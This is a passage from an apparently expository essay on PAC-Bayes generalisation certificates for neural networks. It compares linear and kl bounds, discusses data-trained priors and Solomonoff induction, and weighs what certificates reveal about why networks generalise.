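This number reflects the choice of the linear bound more than PAC-Bayes itself, because the kl bound allows a much larger KL at such low error rates. In the table, all the posterior mass is on the one perfect labelling, and λ is set to the best value for the linear bound, which slightly favours that bound.

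| Groups | Prior mass on the perfect labelling | KL | Linear bound | kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 46 | 0.020 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 0.044 | 0.0040 |
| 400 | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 921 | 0.088 | 0.0154 |

The kl bound gives a certificate below 0.1% for the prior that failed by nine orders of magnitude, and even with 400 groups the certificate only just misses the target of 1.5%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would loosen the requirement, but do not work out by how much. The first four steps of the argument also apply to the kl bound, so the qualitative conclusion still holds: the prior must already favour predictors that do well on the data.

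The theorem also explains why the KL did not grow with the number of weights when the prior was trained on data, a result that had puzzled experimenters. At the optimum, the KL compares two distributions of a single number, the empirical risk, however many weights the network has. Larger networks trained on the first half of the data put more prior mass on low risks, so moving the posterior away from the prior reduces the risk by less. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute weak certificates to a KL that grows with the number of weights. This growth may occur with Gaussian posteriors in practice, but it cannot be a property of the penalty itself.

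### Does PAC-Bayes explain generalisation?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that a small certificate is evidence that a network generalises but gives little insight into why. The same network can get a good bound on real labels and a vacuous one on random labels. If both bounds are the best possible, the theorem implies that the prior gave more mass to predictors that fit the real labels than to predictors that fit the random ones. Explaining the generalisation then requires explaining why the prior suited the real labels. If the prior was trained on half the data, it suited them because ordinary training succeeded, and that success is what needed explaining in the first place.

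This is a strong objection to certificates with learned priors. It is weaker against the certificates of Dziugaite and Roy, whose KL was about forty times larger for random labels than for real ones. They did not train the centre of their prior on the images, so the difference reflects something about the architecture and the task. The bound gives a way to measure this difference and convert it into an error rate, but does not explain why it exists.

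Priors that favour compressible networks can also meet the mass condition without depending on the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept this, but credit the idea of compression rather than PAC-Bayes. This seems a little harsh, because without the bound we could conclude nothing definite about a network's error from its compressed size. But they are right that the bound does not explain why networks trained on natural images compress so well.

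*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland (September 2026), gives a reason to doubt that mathematics alone could fill this gap. If the sets of inputs and labels are finite, then among all functions that fit the training data, every label occurs equally often at an unseen input. A learner with no preference among functions therefore cannot beat chance there. Past experience alone does not help, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is a learning problem of the same kind. Any prior that leads to useful predictions therefore starts from a bias that the data did not supply.

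Their own choice is Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. They measure length relative to the information the learner already has. Used as a PAC-Bayes prior, this weighting would add about ln 2 nats to the bound's complexity term for each bit of the program, the same rate as in a compression bound. Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction exactly, so it is an ideal that cannot supply certificates. If the argument is right, a theory explaining why some priors work would still need an assumption about the world. The certificates hold without that assumption, since a badly chosen prior only loosens them.

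A designer may just want a good training objective or a way to choose settings, not an explanation. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a tenth of MNIST with more than 600 combinations of settings. The certificate for the error rate rose and fell with the test error of the randomised network, and less closely with the test error of the mean weights. These runs used priors trained on part of the data, so the certificate was close to a validation error, and a validation set would probably have ranked the settings about as well. The randomised networks also have twice as many parameters as ordinary ones, and certifying one on all of MNIST with 150,000 draws takes nine billion predictions.
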